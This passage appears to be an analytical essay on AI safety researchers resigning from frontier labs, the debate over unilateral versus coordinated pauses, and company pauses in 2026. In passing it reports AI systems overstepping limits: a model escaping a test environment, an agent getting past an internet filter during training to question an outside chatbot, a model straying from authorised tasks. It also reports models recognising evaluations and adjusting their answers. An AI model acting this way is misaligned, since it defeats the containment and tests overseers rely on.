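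He did not think the race was unstoppable. According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian article that translates most of the thread, he was optimistic about cooperation because the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories easier to reach. He was less confident about preventing a global race, which he wrote might take expensive measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

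Coxon revealed no secrets and rejects the label "whistleblower". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but feared that pressure to move fast would lead teams to skip steps. He also thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and used this to justify carrying on. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still holds shares in OpenAI.

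His colleagues' replies made the thread harder to dismiss. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the thread and gave his estimate of the extinction risk. He said that the risk from present models was low but that he feared superintelligence produced by AI improving itself, and he admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning such a system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior staff were the most concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

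Critics questioned the publicity. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter defending David Sacks, points out that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread, and that staff of AI safety organisations were among the first to share it. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the safety community for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The early story suggests that somebody briefed the newspaper. But a well-prepared announcement can still be true, and Hubinger and Marks had better access to the facts than Coxon's critics did. A better criticism is that his warning was a forecast, and the fact that he worked at Anthropic doesn't prove it right.

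The thread had more than 115 million views within days. The Irish Times reports that some staff soon urged executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. That same week, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

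Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this, because the staff statement and the Hugging Face attack came first. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jasmine Sun writes that public anger about data centres was already merging with fear of uncontrolled agents when Coxon spoke. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with a warning that the "world is in peril", but the companies did not slow down.

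A public resignation can achieve far more than the delay of about two days that a researcher's absence might cause, but only if the timing is right. A researcher planning to follow Coxon should expect her announcement to attract much less attention than his.

### Bengio's letter

A month later, Yoshua Bengio asked others to do what Coxon had done. Bengio helped develop deep learning, the approach behind today's models, and trained many of the people who now build them. His open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addresses researchers who studied under him or learned from his work.

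Bengio begins by admitting that for years he told himself catastrophic risks were remote and that somebody would deal with them in time, because he needed to believe this to continue the work he loved. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier.

He says he is not judging those who stay and admits that they have good reasons, in particular that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely. He also doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time.

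Bengio also offers researchers who leave the companies another place to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and that it has a plan to raise billions more. LawZero gives him an interest in recruiting the companies' staff, but it also partly answers the replaceability problem, because a researcher who moves there contributes to safety work as well as stopping capabilities work.

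Bengio's argument is most convincing for people who train larger and more capable models, because they contribute most to the speed he objects to and a non-profit could use their skills. It is less convincing for someone who studies deception in a company's newest model. If Amodei is right that today's models are the best source of insight into what can go wrong, she would lose much of her research material by leaving. Bengio could reply that her results help the company sell the model. Whether that outweighs the results' value to safety depends on the project and on whether the company lets her publish.

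### The case for staying

The most discussed case against mass resignations is *Against SURA*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He coined "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that careful companies must stop and their staff must quit even if the race would continue without them. Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Under Plan C, which applies if nobody achieves a pause, the careful companies would build powerful AI with as much lead time as possible, use that time to make it safer, and release it just before a less careful rival caught up.

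Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's reasoning as follows. Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. Plan C works better if people who take alignment seriously work at the leading companies. Resignations might help bring about Plan A, but they would leave the companies in worse shape if it failed.

Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because he thinks people who quit and raise the alarm have obviously had an effect. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than it seems, since both want a global pause. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Plan C is effectively the same as the openly aggressive view that America should race to dominate AI, because in both a small group decides that it is good and therefore has to get the dangerous technology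 first. Buterin, who has admired Alexander since his teens, attributes the change in Alexander's thinking to a shift among AI intellectuals in the San Francisco area from building large coalitions to trusting small ones.

Plan C works only if the careful companies have a useful lead and the people who stay can hold their employers back when it matters. The evidence makes both doubtful. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in November several employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios they feared that executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

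Still, some people may be able to do more inside the industry. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who shares much of Coxon's fear, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm in the same week that Coxon resigned. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary quotes his warning that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Both men may have chosen well, because a board member can question executives directly and a researcher four months into a job generally cannot.

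A researcher who stays could apply Rotblat's discipline by writing down what would make her leave. She might resign if the company trained a model whose reasoning nobody could monitor, or if it ignored two of her formal objections. Without such limits, she will easily find a new reason to stay each year.

### Whether a careful company lowers the risk

Amodei gives a similar justification for Anthropic's existence. He says the danger of AI depends heavily on who builds it and how, so a developer that tests its models carefully, publishes its safety methods and argues for good laws can make the whole industry safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so in theory it differs from Alexander's Plan C.

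Hiring is one of its mechanisms. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Refusing a job can therefore be a form of voice if the applicant explains why. The same method would work for someone who turned down Anthropic.

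Amodei accepts that his strategy has a drawback, because it works best for the leading company and being ahead also accelerates the field. As a rough calculation, suppose four companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous system. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the one careful company gets there first and 20% if any of the others does, so the overall chance is 17.5%. If the careful company closed, the chance would be 20%. Acceleration would therefore have to add more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk to defeat the argument.

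But if competition from the careful company made all the companies hurry, and this raised each company's risk by more than a seventh, the world would be safer without the careful company. If the others copied its safety methods and cut their own risk to 18%, the overall chance would fall to 16% before counting the effect of hurrying. The careful company could then raise each company's risk by up to a quarter before it did more harm than good.

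The real values are unknown, but there is evidence on both sides. Evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals is easy to find. In September 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to apply stronger safeguards to more dangerous models, and other leading companies then published their own. More recently, it committed to embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry.

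Anthropic has also become better at speeding up AI. METR, a non-profit whose staff Anthropic let review its data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

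Critics also say that a safety-minded company makes dangerous work respectable. Coxon's career is a small piece of evidence for this. Anthropic's reputation for safety drew him there, and he spent most of his time at the company making models more capable. A graduate who would refuse to work for a company that seemed reckless might accept the same job at Anthropic. Governments may also assume that the danger is being managed well because respected safety researchers work there. On the other hand, Anthropic's researchers have been among the most candid about having no solution, and a less safety-minded company might have discouraged them from speaking.

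Anthropic's record on its own promises weakens its case. Its 2023 policy committed it to define each safety level before reaching the one below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, ASL-3, without publishing all the tests it had promised for recognising the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the original policy "outdated" and said the current one did define the relevant capability thresholds.

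A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. While it has such a lead, it still promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The change fits Amodei's view that stopping alone achieves little, but it removes a commitment that would have held Anthropic back even in a close race, when any company is most tempted to cut corners.

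### What the companies have paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless both paused some of their work since the summer. The pauses were narrower than many headlines suggested.

| When (2026) | Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
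| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI announced the August pause after one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment, and that it moved resources to safety. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging*, adds that the slowdown affected the release of new models. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good results, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, the company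 began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, then its best released model.

The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The company then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but give no figure.

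Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident prompted it. Amodei says the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. During the delay, it moved more people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

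The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. He says even two weeks will keep a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that the company may lengthen the wait.

### Whether stopping alone worked

The pauses clearly gave the companies time for safety work. Anthropic's repairs are the best example, although the number of problems fixed doesn't show how serious they were. A company that finds it can't contain its own agents has good reason to stop running them even if its rivals don't, since the danger comes from its own systems. By this standard, OpenAI was right to pause in September.

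The pauses did not stop the frontier from advancing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. The ChinaTalk discussion that month described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank". Anthropic released two more models in November, the same month it put off pretraining, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

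Rivals were more willing to copy a safety practice than a pause. Altman agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators soon after Amodei announced it, but no competitor has announced a matching delay in pretraining. One would expect this if the Race to the Top works best for measures that do little harm to a company's business. A company can admit a few evaluators without losing customers, but it may lose some if it delays its next model.

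But these episodes are a poor test of what a stronger unilateral pause could do. Most lasted only weeks and affected one stage of development, and no company publicly invited its rivals to do the same by a stated date. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were each dealing with their own incidents, so neither was clearly responding to the other. OpenAI's September pause also followed an accident, so its rivals could see it as a fix for OpenAI's own problem rather than a signal to them.

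Pausing may cost a company less than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Investors may have been reacting to the rest of his essay or to something else, but they did not treat the delay as a disaster.

### Promising to stop if others do

Altman's offer to slow down alongside rivals is a conditional promise. If every company made one and kept it, all of them could stop without any falling behind. The two-state game used earlier for the United States and China shows why a company might make such a promise. With a 20% chance that one developer working alone loses control, each side gets 6 if both stop, −2.5 if both continue, and −4 if it stops alone. A company that stops only when its rival does gets 6 if the rival stops and −2.5 if the rival continues, so it avoids the −4 from stopping alone.

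The promise is therefore better than stopping alone if rivals would continue anyway and the company's absence would not make them much safer. It is also better than continuing without a promise, because the company loses nothing if rivals refuse. Continuing without one makes sense only for a company that thinks the danger is small or wants to win whatever others do.

Two companies that each promise to stop if the other does may both continue in practice, because neither goes first. They also have to agree on what counts as stopping. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). To keep a conditional promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond. Companies rarely act on such evidence, so Irving doubts that persuading them to make conditional promises is easier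 than persuading them to pause.

Irving prefers a limited pause. A company would announce that it had stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, then adapt the definition to bring in other companies and countries. Staff would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If nobody followed, the company would resume training. He thinks Alexander's case against SURA doesn't work against this version, because Alexander was arguing against a pause that would continue whatever others did.

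The same game gives a rough idea of when this gamble is worthwhile. Suppose a temporary pause that fails costs half as much as stopping alone for good. The company would then end up with −3.25 instead of the −2.5 it would get by continuing. If *q* is the chance that the rival follows, pausing first is better when

6*q* − 3.25(1 − *q*) > −2.5,

or when *q* is above about 8%. If the chance of losing control is only 5%, *q* has to be above about 42%. The rival would then also have less reason to follow, since it would gain by continuing alone. A company that really believes the danger is high should thus be willing to try a temporary pause even if it will probably fail.

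Anthropic's November delay has some features of Irving's plan, such as moving staff to security. But Amodei made the delay's length depend on Anthropic's own progress and did not say what he would do if others joined. He could have offered to extend it for as long as OpenAI and Google matched it.

A trigger that everyone can see would help with the problem of who goes first. In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, developers pause when a model fails a safety test and resume the affected work only after reaching set safety thresholds. The simplest of the scheme's four versions is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Companies would not have to guess one another's intentions, but they would need tests they trust. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely recognise when they are being evaluated and take this into account in their answers, so a model might pass a test it should have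 failed.

Companies would also need to know that the others had stopped. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could help if they were allowed to tell outsiders whether a training run had stopped, which they could do without revealing how the company trains its models.
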